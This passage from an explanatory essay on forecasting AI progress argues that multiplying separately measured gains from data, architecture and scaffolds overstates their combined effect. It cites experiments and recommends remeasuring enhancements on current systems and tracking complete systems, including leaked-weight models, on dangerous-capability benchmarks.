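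The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The combined gain is 1.33× when estimated from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but 2.7× when estimated from individual training runs, which seems closer to how the researchers measured the separate changes. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the first estimate by a factor of almost three and the second by about 30%.

In a second experiment, the combined gain also fell short of the product of the separate gains. In Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models with designs and text collections from different years. Moving from 2019 to 2025 text improved efficiency 12.0×, and moving to the 2025 design improved it 3.7×, which multiply to about 44×. Making both changes improved efficiency about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year.

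Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because a model without interactions explains 88% of the variation in scores across 49 combinations. But a good overall fit can hide a large interaction in the combination that matters most, as in Liu's scaffold experiment. Each of the 49 scores came from a single run, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

These experiments give forecasters good reason not to multiply separately measured gains, and to check which model and scale each gain came from. Neither experiment tested prompts, tools or scaffolds, so the results don't show how much to discount those gains. Repeated sampling and a verifier can achieve far more together than their separate gains predict, so cutting that prediction by two-thirds would make it worse. Gundlach and colleagues say that scaffolds might also become more valuable with scale,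 but their study didn't include scaffolds.

### Forecasting from current systems

The simplest remedy is to remeasure each enhancement on the current model, with the rest of the current stack in place. In the worked example, this replaces the published tenfold gain with the twofold one. A forecast for later years should let the gain shrink further if developers are still training models to do what the enhancement does.

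To predict what AI systems will be able to do, it is usually better to forecast the performance of complete systems directly. Epoch AI names its own Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon as possible measures. METR tests models inside scaffolds, so its results already include any overlap or synergy between model and scaffold. The forecaster still has to compare systems that received similar effort, because a change of scaffold can be mistaken for progress between models.

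A trend in complete systems doesn't show what would happen if one cause of progress changed, for example if compute stopped growing. Answering that requires a separate estimate for each cause, but the forecaster can test these estimates against the past. The estimates for last year, multiplied together, should match the measured growth of the whole system. In the example, multiplying the bare model's 50-fold improvement by the tenfold gain still credited to the technique puts the system at 500, but testing the system would show 100.

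Forecasters need a different trend for SaferAI's concern, a model whose weights have leaked or been released. Outsiders keep improving the same weights, so evaluators could test that one model every year with the best enhancements available at the time. Lifland and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities instead of relying on CEGs for an average task, which would avoid converting scores into compute.
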